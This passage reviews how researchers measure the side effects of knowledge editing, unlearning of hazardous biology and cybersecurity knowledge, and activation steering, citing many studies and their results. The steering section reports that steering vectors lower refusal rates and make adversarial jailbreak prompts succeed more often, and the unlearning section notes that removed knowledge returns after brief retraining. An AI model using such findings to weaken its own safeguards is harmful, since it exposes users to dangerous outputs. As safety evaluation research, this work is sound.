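Another control tests whether an edited model avoids the new answer when the prompt rules it out. In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) edited an actress's mother tongue from French to English, then had the model complete a sentence about what her mother tongue is not. The edited model still answered "English". All nine methods they tested failed in this way on all four datasets. When they edited with the negated sentence, the model still answered "English" to the ordinary question. This suggests that the edit links a name to a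 word largely regardless of the sentence around them. How much of the failure is due to editing depends on how well the same models handled "not" before they were edited.

All these controls have an obvious connection to the edit, but an edit can also change facts with no obvious connection to it. Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026), in *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos*, give the example of an edit to a political fact that changes an answer about music. They collected 11,427 facts and, for pairs of these facts, measured how similar the model's internal representations of the two subjects were before any edit. This similarity predicted how much editing one fact would disturb the other, with rank correlations of about 0.70 to 0.92 across three models and five editing methods. The result fits the formula for *s*(*k*), in which side effects depend on how similar the keys are, whether or not a person would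 see a connection. The correlations would probably be lower for randomly chosen facts, because the researchers selected pairs to cover a wide range of disturbance.

### General abilities after many edits

A single edit seldom affects a model's general abilities, but the effects of hundreds or thousands of edits can accumulate. *MetaKE* (2026) describes 3,000 edits to a Llama 3 model, which was given six general tests after every 500 edits. Five are language tests, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical, and the sixth is MMLU. After edits with MEMIT and two of its variants, scores fell sharply and came close to zero on several tests. Scores were much more stable with AlphaEdit, which confines changes to directions that the sampled keys hardly use.

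Newer methods preserve general test scores through more edits. With the method in *HiEdit* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model scored about as well on most general tests after 10,000 edits as before, while most scores for the older methods dropped sharply after 5,000. *EngramEdit* (2026) reports that a model kept over 96% of its average score on six tests after 5,000 edits. The loss was larger than average on one of them, MRPC, which tests whether a model can tell if two sentences mean the same thing.

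These tests are far controls for any particular fact, so a model could pass them all and still give the wrong colour for the Eiffel Tower. But studies that check only nearby facts can miss a general collapse. In *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, Anand (2026) made 1,000 edits to each of two 7-billion-parameter models. In three of the five combinations of model and method, MMLU accuracy fell to about the level of guessing. Edit success stayed at 100% in all these runs, and the scores on neighbouring facts looked normal.

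One of the three was AlphaEdit on a Qwen model, which scored 27.5%. This seems to conflict with AlphaEdit's stability in the *MetaKE* experiments, but those used a different model, and a method's good results on one model are weak evidence that it will do well on another. Anand also used 20,000 text samples instead of the usual 100,000 to estimate which keys to protect, which may have weakened the protection.

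MMLU has blind spots of its own. Just as removing one attention head from Llama-3.1-8B wrecked its maths and left its MMLU score intact, one of Anand's methods left MMLU at exactly 62.75% and still caused damage. The method was a cautious form of LoRA, which trains small additional matrices instead of the full weights. Anand tested whether the edited model could still judge evidence about facts that no edit had touched. Each question came with a passage that either supported the answer the model remembered or asserted another one. The measure was

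log P(other answer) − log P(remembered answer)

Before editing, this quantity varied widely between facts because the model relied on its memory in some cases and on the passage in others. After the LoRA edits, its spread on false passages was 36% smaller. It also became a worse predictor of whether the model was right, and a score for this error rose by 0.107, compared with 0.005 after random changes of the same size in the same layers. Even random damage that cut the MMLU score to 37% raised the error score by only 0.088, so a general loss of ability does not explain the effect.

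In a deliberately hard test, where each question came with a correct, an outdated and a misleading retrieved document, accuracy fell from 59% to 47% after LoRA edits and to 45% after MEMIT edits. The LoRA edits also did harm by an older measure, nearly tripling perplexity on ordinary text from 9.8 to 29.0, so a study that measured perplexity as well as MMLU would have detected a problem.

### Facts that should change

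Some changes outside the edited sentence are correct consequences of the edit rather than collateral effects. If a model is edited to put the Eiffel Tower in New York, it should also place the tower in the United States, not France. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, call such consequences ripple effects. Their benchmark, RippleEdits, has six criteria, four for facts that should change and two for facts that should stay the same. The table applies five of them to the Eiffel Tower. The last criterion needs a relation with several answers, so for that one the table uses their example of adding a sibling to the musician Prince.

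| Criterion | Question | Right answer after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Logical consequence | Which country is the Eiffel Tower in? | The United States |
| Fact about the new answer | Who is mayor of the city where the Eiffel Tower stands? | The mayor of New York |
| Fact that leads to the subject | In which city is the tower named after Gustave Eiffel? | New York |
| Another name | Where is *la Dame de fer*? | New York |
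| Another property | When did the Eiffel Tower open? | 1889, as before |
| Other answers to the same question | Who else is a sibling of Prince? | Tyka Nelson, as before |

Cohen and colleagues tested only successful edits, using only questions whose underlying facts the model knew beforehand. The edited models generally answered correctly when a question used another name for the subject, but they did poorly on most other criteria. With ROME on GPT-2 XL, accuracy was 27% on logical consequences of the edit, about 38% on each of the two kinds of question that combine the edit with another fact, and 38% on other properties of the subject. The model had known those properties before the edit, so it lost more than half of the facts it should have kept. This agrees with the result of Wang, Tang and colleagues.

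Cohen and colleagues also read 200 of ROME's failures in each of three models. The model gave its old answer in only 20% to 27% of them. In the rest, it gave a wrong or unrelated answer or none at all. So in most failures, the edit disturbed an answer without correcting it, rather than failing to spread.

Stating the new fact in the prompt, with the words "Imagine that", worked better than changing the weights. On LLaMA, it beat ROME by 29 points on average. The model could therefore often work out a fact's consequences when the fact was in the prompt, but much less often when an edit had put it in the weights. Newer editing methods have not closed this gap. In the 100 edits to well-known subjects reported in *SUIT* (2025), accuracy on logical consequences was 19% for MEMIT, 21% for AlphaEdit and 26% for SUIT. Accuracy on properties that should have stayed the same was 22%, 60% and 50%, respectively.

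A fact can serve as a control only if the edit does not imply that it should change, and somebody has to decide what an edit implies. For 54 relations in RippleEdits, Cohen and colleagues listed by hand which relations depend on which. If someone's mother changes, for example, their siblings, aunts and uncles may change too. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) describes how to draw up part of such a list by prompting a language model. If the US president changes, the first lady should change too, but the country's capital, currency and continent should not.

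It is harder to decide which other facts should change after an invented edit than after a real update. When a footballer changes clubs, researchers can check what else changed. But an edit that places the Eiffel Tower in New York does not specify whether somebody moved the tower there or it always stood there. If somebody moved it, Paris still built it for the world's fair of 1889. If it was always in New York, that fact is doubtful. Researchers could therefore disagree about whether a changed answer about the fair is a collateral effect or a sensible inference.

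This makes nearby facts difficult to use as controls. The facts an edit is most likely to damage are often close to it, but these are also the facts most likely to change correctly as a result of it. Distant facts can be more safely classified as ones that should stay the same, but they seldom reveal the damage. Cohen and colleagues leave out distant facts and acknowledge that it is unclear how to determine automatically which facts an edit should affect.

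### What counts as unchanged

To check that an edit left other facts unchanged, most studies compare the edited model's answers with reference answers from the dataset. This assumes that the model would have given those answers before the edit. If it would not have, its failure to give them afterwards doesn't show that the edit caused damage. Liu and colleagues checked the assumption for 2,000 control questions from zsRE, using another language model as the judge. Only about 33% of the reference answers agreed with Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers before any edit, compared with 51% for CounterFact.

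The usual scoring rules add errors of their own, and Liu and colleagues tested three of them on the unedited model:

- Exact match requires the reference wording, so "MIT" is wrong if the dataset has "Massachusetts Institute of Technology". On the zsRE questions where the model agreed with the dataset, it still scored only 0.5%.
- Token accuracy shows the model the reference answer and checks whether it would have predicted each token from those before it. After "Massachusetts", the words "Institute of Technology" are easy to guess whatever the question was. The model scored 37.6% even on the zsRE questions where it disagreed with the dataset.
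- The neighbourhood score compares only two answers. On the CounterFact questions where the model disagreed with the dataset, it still scored 81.2%.

The last result may explain how Anand's collapsed models kept normal scores on neighbouring facts. A model that gives Paris a probability of 2% and New York 1% passes the test for the Louvre, even though 2% is a very low probability for the correct answer.

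The alternative is to compare the edited model with the model before the edit. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues had already done this in 2023 with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which Liu and colleagues also use. Write *P*(*w*) for the probability that the original model gives to *w* as the next token, and *P*\*(*w*) for the probability after the edit:

divergence = Σ *P*(*w*) × log(*P*(*w*) ÷ *P*\*(*w*))

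The sum runs over every token in the vocabulary. It is zero if the edit changes nothing, and grows as the two sets of probabilities become more different. Suppose that the original model assigns 80% probability to Paris as the location of the Louvre and 5% to New York, and an edit changes these to 45% and 40%. The neighbourhood score counts this as a full success because Paris is still more likely than New York. The divergence is 0.8 × log(0.8 ÷ 0.45) + 0.05 × log(0.05 ÷ 0.4), or about 0.36, if the other probabilities stay the same. Liu and colleagues also report a measure that is easier to read, the share of the original model's *k* most likely next tokens that remain in the top *k* after the edit.

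To compare the measures, they made 2,000 edits with MEMIT and varied λ, the weight of the preservation term. A smaller λ lets the edits disturb other keys more, so scores on a good measure of specificity should get worse. These are some of the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on CounterFact.

| λ | Exact match | Neighbourhood score | Divergence | Same top token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 21.3% | 89.3% | 0 | 100% |
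| 1,500,000 | 22.2% | 89.7% | 0.015 | 95.4% |
| 15,000 (the usual value) | 23.4% | 87.7% | 0.431 | 76.8% |
| 150 | 23.0% | 87.1% | 0.552 | 74.1% |

At the usual setting, the edits changed the model's most likely next token for almost a quarter of the control questions, while the neighbourhood score fell by less than two points. Liu and colleagues then ranked six settings, including the unedited model, by how much the edits disturbed the protected keys. They compared this ranking with the one each measure gave, using a rank correlation in which 1 is perfect agreement. The correlation was 1.00 for both before-and-after measures on both datasets. On CounterFact, it was 0.20 for exact match and 0.87 for the neighbourhood score. On zsRE, it was 0.73 for exact match and 0.60 for token accuracy.

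The zsRE figures are worse than they look, because Liu and colleagues ignore the sign of the correlation. Both reference-based scores mostly rose as the preservation term became weaker. Token accuracy, for example, rose from 38.5% before editing to 42.9% at the weakest setting, although the model's top token had stayed the same for only 29% of the questions. The rise more likely came from the model learning to answer in the dataset's question-and-answer style, which the 2,000 edits used, than from a slight improvement in its other knowledge.

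The perfect correlations are also weaker evidence than they seem, because they rest on six settings and the preservation term penalises changes from the original model, which is what the new measures detect. Stronger evidence comes from a comparison of ten editing methods on the two datasets. If some methods are more specific than others, they should rank similarly on both. The average rank correlation was 0.82 for the before-and-after measures and 0.10 for the reference-based ones. The choice of measure also affects which method looks best. On CounterFact, AlphaEdit and MEMIT had nearly equal neighbourhood scores of 87.2% and 87.7%, but their divergences were 0.63 and 0.43.

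Before-and-after measures also have limits. Liu and colleagues compare only the first token after the question, so they can miss changes later in an answer. The divergence also counts harmless changes, such as starting with "The" instead of "It". A method can also score well by hardly editing the model. WISE, which stores new facts in a separate memory, had the lowest divergence on CounterFact (0.09), but only 18% of its edits succeeded.

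Comparing an edited model with the original is only appropriate for facts that should stay the same. After the Eiffel Tower edit, a low divergence is good for the Louvre's location, but for the Eiffel Tower's country it means that the model still outputs France. Testing that fact requires a new reference answer derived from the edit.

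## What unlearning is checked against

A knowledge edit targets one fact, but unlearning usually targets a whole subject or set of documents. Researchers train the model to lose what is in a forget set, such as papers about dangerous viruses. Most methods also use a retain set of other texts on which the model should not change. Afterwards the researchers ask the model questions about the forgotten subject. They typically also give it a general benchmark such as MMLU, as evidence that it has lost nothing else.

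Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM UNLEARNING EVALUATION WITH TRIAGE*, applied twelve unlearning methods to Llama-3.1-8B to make it forget hazardous biology and cybersecurity. One method, RMU, disturbs the model's activations on the forget set and penalises changes to them on the retain set. RMU cut accuracy on WMDP's biology questions from 69.8% to 32.9% and on its cybersecurity questions from 44.2% to 25.9%, where guessing scores 25%. Accuracy on MMLU fell only from 66.3% to 64.3%. By the usual test, RMU removed most of the hazardous knowledge and hardly anything else.

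### What the MMLU score leaves out

A few MMLU subjects are close to those targeted for unlearning, and Ataee and Triantafillou scored three of them separately. The table gives accuracy in per cent for five of the methods. ATU left the model almost unchanged, so its row serves as a baseline.

| Method | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | College biology | Virology | Computer security | All of MMLU |
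|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATU | 70 | 44 | 77 | 53 | 82 | 66.1 |
| RMU | 33 | 26 | 74 | 49 | 58 | 64.3 |
| DPO | 64 | 39 | 75 | 53 | 70 | 64.5 |
| SimNPO | 50 | 27 | 76 | 51 | 48 | 60.9 |
| Adaptive-RMU | 27 | 26 | 71 | 31 | 32 | 60.4 |

RMU lowered the MMLU computer security score by 24 points. Chance is unlikely to explain so large a drop, even though the subject has only 100 questions. Adaptive-RMU, a variant of RMU, lowered computer security by 50 points and virology by 22, leaving both not far above guessing. The overall MMLU score fell by less than 6 points. Question format can't explain the larger drops in these two subjects, because the rest of MMLU has the same format.

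The MMLU average barely reflects these losses because the three subjects make up only about 400 of its roughly 14,000 questions. A model that guessed on all three would lose only a point or two overall. The choice of near control also matters, since none of these methods lowered college biology by more than 6 points, and a researcher who checked only that subject would have missed most of the damage.

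### Loss at every distance from the target

In *RippleBench*, Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025) measured how unlearning affects knowledge that lies between the forgotten subject and unrelated subjects. They started from WMDP's 1,273 biology questions. Claude Sonnet 4 named the topic of each question, which gave 584 different topics. For each topic, a search program found the 1,000 Wikipedia articles closest to it in meaning. Claude then extracted five to ten facts from each article and wrote five multiple-choice questions about them. Many articles are close to several topics, so there are only 352,961 different questions, and the same question can count at several distances.

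Distance can be an article's rank in the search results, as in these examples for the topic "Influenza B virus".

| Rank | Examples of articles |
|---|---|
| Up to 10 | Influenza A virus, H3N2 |
| 10–50 | Avian influenza, viral pneumonia |
| 50–100 | Rhinovirus, enterovirus |
| 100–250 | Positive-strand RNA virus |
| 250–500 | Herd immunity, DNA sequencing |
| Over 500 | British Library cyberattack, lists of films |

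The same rank can indicate different degrees of relevance for different topics. Wikipedia has so much about influenza that an article at rank 400 may still be relevant, while the neighbours of a rarer topic stop being relevant much sooner. Words with several meanings also bring in unrelated articles. The neighbours of "Agent Orange", the herbicide, include an album and the blood orange. Rinberg and colleagues therefore used the similarity score itself instead of the rank for their main results.

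For a topic *c*, the loss is the accuracy of the original model on questions about *c* minus the accuracy of the unlearned model. The ripple effect at distance *x* from the target is then

*R*(*x*) = average loss over all topics at distance *x*

This gives a curve instead of one score for the retain set. The definition also works with other measures of performance and distance.

Rinberg and colleagues drew this curve for eight methods on Llama3-8B-Instruct, using unlearned models that Zora Che and colleagues had released in 2025. All eight methods reduced accuracy most near the target, and with nearly all of them accuracy recovered with distance. It recovered smoothly with ELM, which trains the model to imitate one that does not know the subject. Losses were steep at every distance with TAR, which also trains the model to resist relearning, and with gradient difference, which raises the error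 on the forget set while holding it down on the retain set. According to the paper's conclusion, all eight methods caused some loss far from the target, but its appendix describes RR and PB&J as close to the original model there.

Earlier tests of the same methods on MMLU found only minimal losses. Dilution can explain this for methods that mainly damage topics near the target, but not for TAR and gradient difference, because a loss at every distance should also show up on MMLU. Perhaps the Wikipedia questions cover more obscure facts, which a model loses first. The settings also matter. In experiments by Ataee and Triantafillou, gradient difference lowered Llama-3.1-8B's MMLU score to 24%, which is no better than guessing.

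61 recruits checked the steps used to build the benchmark. When one article in a pair ranked in the top ten and the other was distant, they picked the closer one in 85% to 97% of cases. When both were distant, they did no better than chance, so broad bands of distance are more meaningful than individual ranks. Their accuracy on the questions did not depend on distance, so differences in question difficulty are unlikely to have produced the shape of the curves.

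One possible weakness is that the right answer is B or C in 82% of the questions. Rinberg and colleagues argue that this skew does not affect the comparison, because both models answer the same questions. But the skew could still matter if unlearning changes which letter a model tends to pick when guessing. A broken model would score 44% if it always answered C, but 10% if it always answered A.

They also conclude that the curve depends on the method, not the model, because ELM's curve was nearly the same in four model families and RMU's in the two they tested. Ataee and Triantafillou found RMU much less consistent. It removed nothing from Qwen3-32B, which still scored 83% on WMDP biology, while it cut Zephyr-7B's MMLU score from 60% to 51%. The curves may be stable only across models from which the method removes knowledge roughly equally well.

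The result also depends on when training stops. Over eight successive checkpoints, RMU's accuracy fell steadily, whereas ELM's dropped early and then partly recovered.

### Why nearby questions fared better than the test items

The losses near the target were large but much smaller than those on the original WMDP questions. Someone who saw only the WMDP score could believe that a model had forgotten a subject even though it could still answer many questions about closely related articles. Rinberg and colleagues infer that current methods suppress particular wordings more than the underlying concepts.

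Other evidence suggests the knowledge is still in the model. Ataee and Triantafillou trained the RMU model further on just 50 documents from the forget set, and its accuracy on WMDP biology rose from 33% to 69%. The model is unlikely to have learned the answers to so many questions from those documents alone.

It is harder to show that the methods suppress only particular wordings, because the two sets of questions differ in more than their distance from the target. The WMDP questions require specialist knowledge, while Claude wrote the other set from Wikipedia articles. On a subset of the Wikipedia questions chosen to be easy, the recruits answered almost half correctly without seeing the facts. A model that had lost its specialist knowledge might therefore still do fairly well on the Wikipedia questions. A more direct test would be to reword the WMDP questions without changing their meaning.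 If the methods suppress only particular wordings, accuracy should recover.

### Other ways to fill the gap

Instead of a continuous scale, Ataee and Triantafillou add one set of texts between the target and everything else. They divide the data into a forget set *F*, adjacent texts *A* from the same field that the model should still know, and generic text *G*. Write Δ for how much unlearning changes the model on a set. A specific method should give

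Δ(*F*) ≫ Δ(*A*) ≈ Δ(*G*)

and a method that damages the whole field gives

Δ(*A*) ≈ Δ(*F*) ≫ Δ(*G*)

A test with only *F* and *G* cannot tell these apart, because Δ(*F*) is large and Δ(*G*) is small in both.

Their Δ measures change inside the model. For every weight they examine, they calculate how strongly the model's error on a text responds to a small change in that weight, square the result, and average it over the texts. Δ is the percentage by which this list of sensitivities changes. On Llama-3.1-8B, RMU's Δ was 7.05% for *F*, 6.04% for *A* and 0.24% for *G*. It was the only one of the twelve methods to qualify as specific, and only narrowly. Three methods hardly changed the model, four changed it at least as much on the adjacent texts as on the forget set, and four also damaged it heavily on generic text.

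A change in sensitivity need not mean lost knowledge. Across the twelve methods, the gap Δ(*F*) − Δ(*A*) was almost uncorrelated with the corresponding gap in accuracy (*r* = −0.13). DPO changed sensitivity on the adjacent texts most, by 17.82%, but reduced accuracy on adjacent subjects by only 6.6% of its original value. It also multiplied perplexity on the adjacent texts by about 10²⁸, while perplexity on generic text stayed the same. The model could apparently still answer multiple-choice questions in a field whose texts it could no longer predict, so a multiple-choice control would miss this damage, however close its subject was to the target.

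In *PREUNLEARN*, Su, Shah and Le (2026) also used three layers: the forget set, other passages from the same field, and passages from other fields. They sorted Wikipedia passages into ten clusters by meaning and drew ten forget sets of 50 passages from each cluster. They ran three unlearning methods on two models with each forget set. On average, the damage always declined from one layer to the next but did not disappear. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B after gradient ascent, which trains the model to do worse on the forget set.

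| Passages | Perplexity multiplied by | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget set | 4.97 | 61.4% | 52.1% |
| Same field | 3.49 | 57.9% | 54.3% |
| Other fields | 2.31 | 59.0% | 56.2% |

After gradient ascent, the model lost nearly as much accuracy on other fields as on the same field, so even far controls would have revealed the damage. But gradient ascent is an unusually blunt method. The other two, NPO and UNDIAL, multiplied perplexity by at most 1.65, even on the forget set.

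Su and colleagues then tried to predict the damage before any unlearning, using only features of the texts, such as their length, vocabulary and similarity. They predicted this ratio for each pair of a forget set and a test set:

log(perplexity after ÷ before, on the test set) ÷ log(perplexity after ÷ before, on the forget set)

A value of 0 means that the test set is unharmed, and 1 means that it is harmed as much as the forget set. The best single predictor was the distance between the two sets' average representations in a separate model. This resembles the finding of Baser and colleagues that the side effects of an edit follow similarities that existed before it. The accuracy of the predictions is unclear because, for UNDIAL, Su and colleagues report a rank correlation of at least 0.86 in one place and 0.59 in another, for what appears to be the same test.

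Distance does not determine whether a model should keep a fact that is in both the forget set and the retain set. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025) give the example of a newspaper report about an earthquake that Wikipedia also describes. If the newspaper's report is removed, the model should lose the wording but keep the facts. Their benchmark, DUSK, consists of five documents about 120 invented professors. Sixty professors appear in all five documents, each time in a different style, and each document also describes twelve who appear nowhere else. After unlearning one document, a model should lose the information about its twelve unique professors but keep the information about the sixty shared ones. The shared professors, who make up five-sixths of the profiles in the forget set, therefore serve as controls.

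Because the professors are invented, Jeung and colleagues can also train a model without the document and use that model as the standard. Most of the nine methods they tested removed the document's wording, but often failed to remove the unique facts without damaging the shared ones. The researchers could not have found this with a retain set that had nothing in common with the forget set.

### How the choice of forget set changes the result

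Most benchmarks supply the forget set, but a real request may specify only what the model should stop doing. Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026), in *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, studied requests to stop a model from reproducing 50 songs or books word for word. The text of a famous work is scattered across the training data. For example, parts of the song "Never Gonna Give You Up" occur in at least 147 documents of one training corpus, and its lines also appear in computer code and a sandwich review.

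Jha and colleagues compared four ways of choosing the forget set for the same request. Three searched training data for text that matched the works, and the fourth used the same passages they later tested the model on. They counted a 100-character passage as reproducible if the model, given the preceding 100 characters, assigned it a probability of at least 0.1%. The table shows averages over six models, all unlearned with SimNPO.

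| Source of the forget set | Fall in reproducible passages, requested works | Fall in reproducible passages, other works | Change on questions about the works (points) | Change on six general benchmarks (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search, early training data | 21% | 23% | −1.1 | −0.5 |
| Keyword search, later training data | 21% | 26% | −1.5 | −1.0 |
| Exact matches, later training data | 22% | 26% | −1.2 | −0.4 |
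| The test passages | 99% | 86% | −6.5 | −5.5 |

None of the four was selective. The searches suppressed slightly more passages from other works than from the requested works, and the test passages suppressed nearly everything.

The effect of a forget set also depends on the method. In three of the models, the forget sets from the early training data reduced the requested passages by 10% with SimNPO and by 98% with UNDIAL. UNDIAL also reduced passages from other works by 84%. A method can therefore look weak because of the forget set used with it. The forget sets also differed in size, so some of the differences in results may come from the amount of training rather than the choice of text.

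General benchmarks could miss large unintended losses. When UNDIAL used the test passages, the models lost 84% of the passages they could reproduce from works that nobody had asked to remove, yet their average on the six general benchmarks rose by 0.1 points.

Even a small change to the forget set can matter. *UPCORE* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) left out the 10% of questions that the model represented most unusually. After gradient ascent, the model scored 0.35 on an overall measure of retained abilities, compared with 0.18 for the full forget set and 0.21 when a random 10% was left out. The original model scored 0.43. The gain was much smaller on questions closely related to the forgotten topic, where the unlearned model scored 0.19 with the smaller forget set and 0.14 with the full one, compared with 0.82 for the original model. Leaving out the unusual questions therefore looks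 like a good remedy when judged by the overall score, but a poor one when judged by closely related questions.

### Where the target ends

Gradient ascent also lowered the model's score on the questions that Patil and colleagues had left out of the unlearning data, from 1.00 to 0.05. They count this as a success because these questions belong to the topic that the model should forget, but they count the similar fall on closely related questions as damage. Unlearning spread beyond its training data in both cases, so the judgment depends on which questions are counted as part of the topic.

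If the request is to remove certain documents, the boundary is clear in principle, because the result should match a model trained without them. DUSK uses this standard. A request to remove an ability, such as knowing how to make a biological weapon, has no such standard because no list of documents defines the ability.

Ataee and Triantafillou require that no question in the adjacent set depend on information that the request covers. They acknowledge that no measurement of the model can check this and that people have to decide it. Biology has many hard cases. For example, a hospital needs basic knowledge of how a virus spreads through the air to plan its ventilation, but the same knowledge is useful to someone who wants to start an epidemic. As with the facts that an edit implies, the most informative controls are those whose right answers are most open to dispute.

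A thorough method may have to damage some harmless knowledge. Rinberg and colleagues point out that a model can sometimes rebuild a removed ability from harmless pieces, so removing it permanently would mean removing some of those pieces too. They expect a good curve to show a large loss near the target and a small one far away, but they leave open how it should fall in between.

The same result can therefore support opposite conclusions. Adaptive-RMU's loss of 22 points on virology is serious damage if the model was supposed to keep its knowledge of virology, but partial success if it was supposed to forget much of it. The good scores on questions close to WMDP's could mean that unlearning was precise or that it was incomplete. A researcher who decides what the model should forget after seeing the results can always describe a loss on a related topic as intended.

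Not everything outside the unlearning request is worth keeping, either. Jha and colleagues count it as damage when a model can no longer recite songs that nobody asked to remove. A company worried about copyright might welcome that loss, but it would still want the model to answer questions about those songs.

### When the control data were also training data

All twelve methods that Ataee and Triantafillou tested penalise changes on retained text, some with a large weight. A good score on that text or very similar text may therefore show only that the penalty worked.

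A bad score on the retain set is much more informative than a good one, because it means the model got worse at something the training was meant to protect. The retain set can therefore help a researcher tell whether a method is destructive, but it is poor evidence that nothing else changed.

The same problem affects the forget set. Jha and colleagues suppressed 99% of their test passages by training on them, but they treat this as a check on their evaluation, not as a realistic method. Someone who must choose the forget set without seeing the test cannot expect such a result.

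Su and colleagues kept the passages for forgetting, retaining and testing separate, so no test passage from outside the forget set was also a training passage. This is a clear improvement, but the retain set and the same-field test passages still came from the same cluster. A method that did well on those test passages might protect only that cluster.

Comparing scores inside and outside the retain set can overstate the effect of the retain penalty, because the data outside the set may be closer to the forgotten topic. In the experiment by Patil and colleagues, gradient ascent on the full forget set left the model with 70% of its original score on the retain set, but only 18% on questions closely related to the forgotten topic. The penalty covered only the retain set, but the retain set was also about a different topic. The model kept 67% of its score on questions about real authors, which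 were equally remote from the forgotten topic and not covered by the penalty, and 51% on general questions about the world. Most of the difference between 70% and 18% may therefore be due to distance from the forgotten topic and not to the penalty. To separate the two, researchers could put half of the closely related questions in the retain set and test the model on the other half.

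## Which other behaviours are measured when a model is steered

The usual steering vector is a difference of means, which researchers add to the residual stream:

*v* = mean activation on wanted examples − mean activation on unwanted examples

*h*′ = *h* + α*v*

Here *h* is the residual stream at a chosen layer and token position, and α sets the steering strength. A negative α pushes the model away from the behaviour.

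Anything else that differs on average between the two sets of examples also becomes part of the steering vector *v*. If the polite examples are longer than the rude ones, for instance, a politeness vector may make answers longer too. Researchers can detect such effects only if they measure the affected behaviours.

### Near controls under ordinary and changed conditions

Goyal and Daumé mainly targeted over-refusal of harmless requests. They also measured unrelated abilities and a closely related behaviour, the refusal of harmful requests. They measured this refusal again under changed conditions, with the harmful requests placed inside adversarial prompts, which people write to get round a model's safeguards.

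The experiments apply five steering methods to four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B with two of the methods, difference of means and partial orthogonalisation. Partial orthogonalisation computes one direction for mistaken refusals and one for justified refusals, subtracts the shared part from the mistaken-refusal direction, and removes what is left of that direction from the model's activations.

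| Test | Unsteered | Difference of means | Partial orthogonalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless but dangerous-sounding requests answered | 84% | 92% | 93% |
| The same, from a harder dataset | 43% | 58% | 100% |
| MMLU | 55% | 48% | 54% |
| GSM8K | 45% | 50% | 47% |
| Safety on harmful requests | 97% | 93% | 94% |
| Safety on harmful requests in adversarial prompts | 55% | 27% | 30% |

Both methods reduced over-refusal. Goyal and Daumé found no statistically significant loss on the general benchmarks or on ordinary harmful requests, although a 7-point drop on MMLU is still a concern. On adversarial prompts, the model's safety score fell by about half. Safety on these prompts fell by 5 to 30 points in all 20 combinations of method and model, while safety on ordinary harmful requests changed by between −10 and +5 points.

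These results come from a variant in which Goyal and Daumé protected the related behaviour. Partial orthogonalisation protects it by design. For the difference of means, they added harmful requests paired with refusals to the wanted examples. Without these examples, safety was almost the same, at 94% on ordinary harmful requests and 27% on adversarial ones. One reason may be that they also chose α by how well it separated harmless from harmful requests, so the related behaviour influenced the steering even without the extra examples.

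A ceiling effect explains part of the contrast between ordinary and adversarial prompts. The unsteered model already gave safe answers to 97% of ordinary harmful requests. Steering lowered this to 93%, which divides the odds of a safe answer by about 2.4. On adversarial prompts, steering lowered the rate from 55% to 27%, which divides the odds by about 3.3. These ratios are rough, because near 100% a few answers change the odds a lot, but they suggest that steering weakened ordinary refusals more than the 4-point drop implies. The ceiling cannot explain the results for Gemma-2-2B, where steering with the difference of means raised the rate of safe answers from 92% to 96% on ordinary harmful requests and lowered it from 60% to 44% on adversarial ones.

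In their other case, Goyal and Daumé steered models to follow a supplied passage when it contradicts the model's memory. The related behaviour was answering from memory without a passage, and the changed condition was a passage on a similar topic that does not answer the question. For example, a question about who won a college basketball championship in 1994 came with a passage naming the 1996 winner. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering with the difference of means raised agreement with relevant passages from 35% to 52%. Accuracy fell from 49% to 48% without a passage, but from 46% to 25% with an irrelevant one. The two controls started at nearly the same level, so a ceiling does not explain why one fell much more than the other.

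In both cases the steering seems to have affected more than intended. A model that has become more likely to follow passages also follows useless ones. For refusals, Goyal and Daumé plotted the activations in two dimensions and found that those for harmful requests in adversarial prompts lie close to those for harmless requests. Steering a model towards answering harmless requests may therefore also affect how it responds to the disguised harmful ones. But they compared the steered models only with unsteered ones, so their results do not show how much a random vector of equal size would have reduced safety.

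### Traits with no obvious link to safety

Refusing too much and refusing correctly are closely related, so some interference between them is unsurprising. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) steered six models towards traits such as openness, sycophancy and self-awareness, then counted how often the models gave unsafe answers to 100 harmful requests. Depending on the trait and the model, steering raised the success rate of adversarial prompts by up to 57 percentage points or lowered it by up to 50. Without adversarial wording, the changes were usually below 15 points, but steering a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model towards self-awareness, for example, raised the share of unsafe answers from 4% to 42%.

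A trait's name did not reliably predict how steering towards it would change other behaviours. Steering towards sycophancy generally made models less safe, as one might expect from making them more agreeable. But steering towards coordination with other AI systems made them safer, and so did steering towards opposition to LGBTQ rights, which also made one model family refuse many more harmless requests. A researcher who chose control behaviours because they sounded related to the trait could easily have left out refusals.

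To look for an explanation, Li and colleagues compared the direction of each steering vector with a refusal direction, which they computed by subtracting the mean activation on harmless requests from the mean on harmful ones. They measured cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite vectors. In five of the six models, vectors that pointed away from the refusal direction made one kind of adversarial prompt more successful, with correlations of −0.92 to −0.95. The smallest model showed no such relationship.

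Li and colleagues removed this overlap by subtracting the part of each steering vector that lay along the refusal direction, but this reduced the average change in safety by only 11% to 25%, depending on the model. They suggest that refusal depends on more than one direction, or that later layers rebuild the part they removed. In these models, the overlap was a good warning sign of lost safety, but most of the loss occurred even without it in the vector.

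Steering can also affect aspects of safety other than refusal. *SteeringSafety* (2025) describes tests of five steering methods on three models, using 18 datasets that cover nine aspects of safety, such as bias, hallucination and moral judgement. Steering a model to refuse less lowered its scores on commonsense morality by up to 26% and worsened some social behaviours by up to 76%. Steering that targeted hallucination shifted political views by up to 25% to the right in one model and 28% to the left in another. These are the largest effects among many comparisons, so a typical effect is smaller, but the political shifts show that even the direction of a side effect may differ between models.

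### Removing the harmful part of a vector

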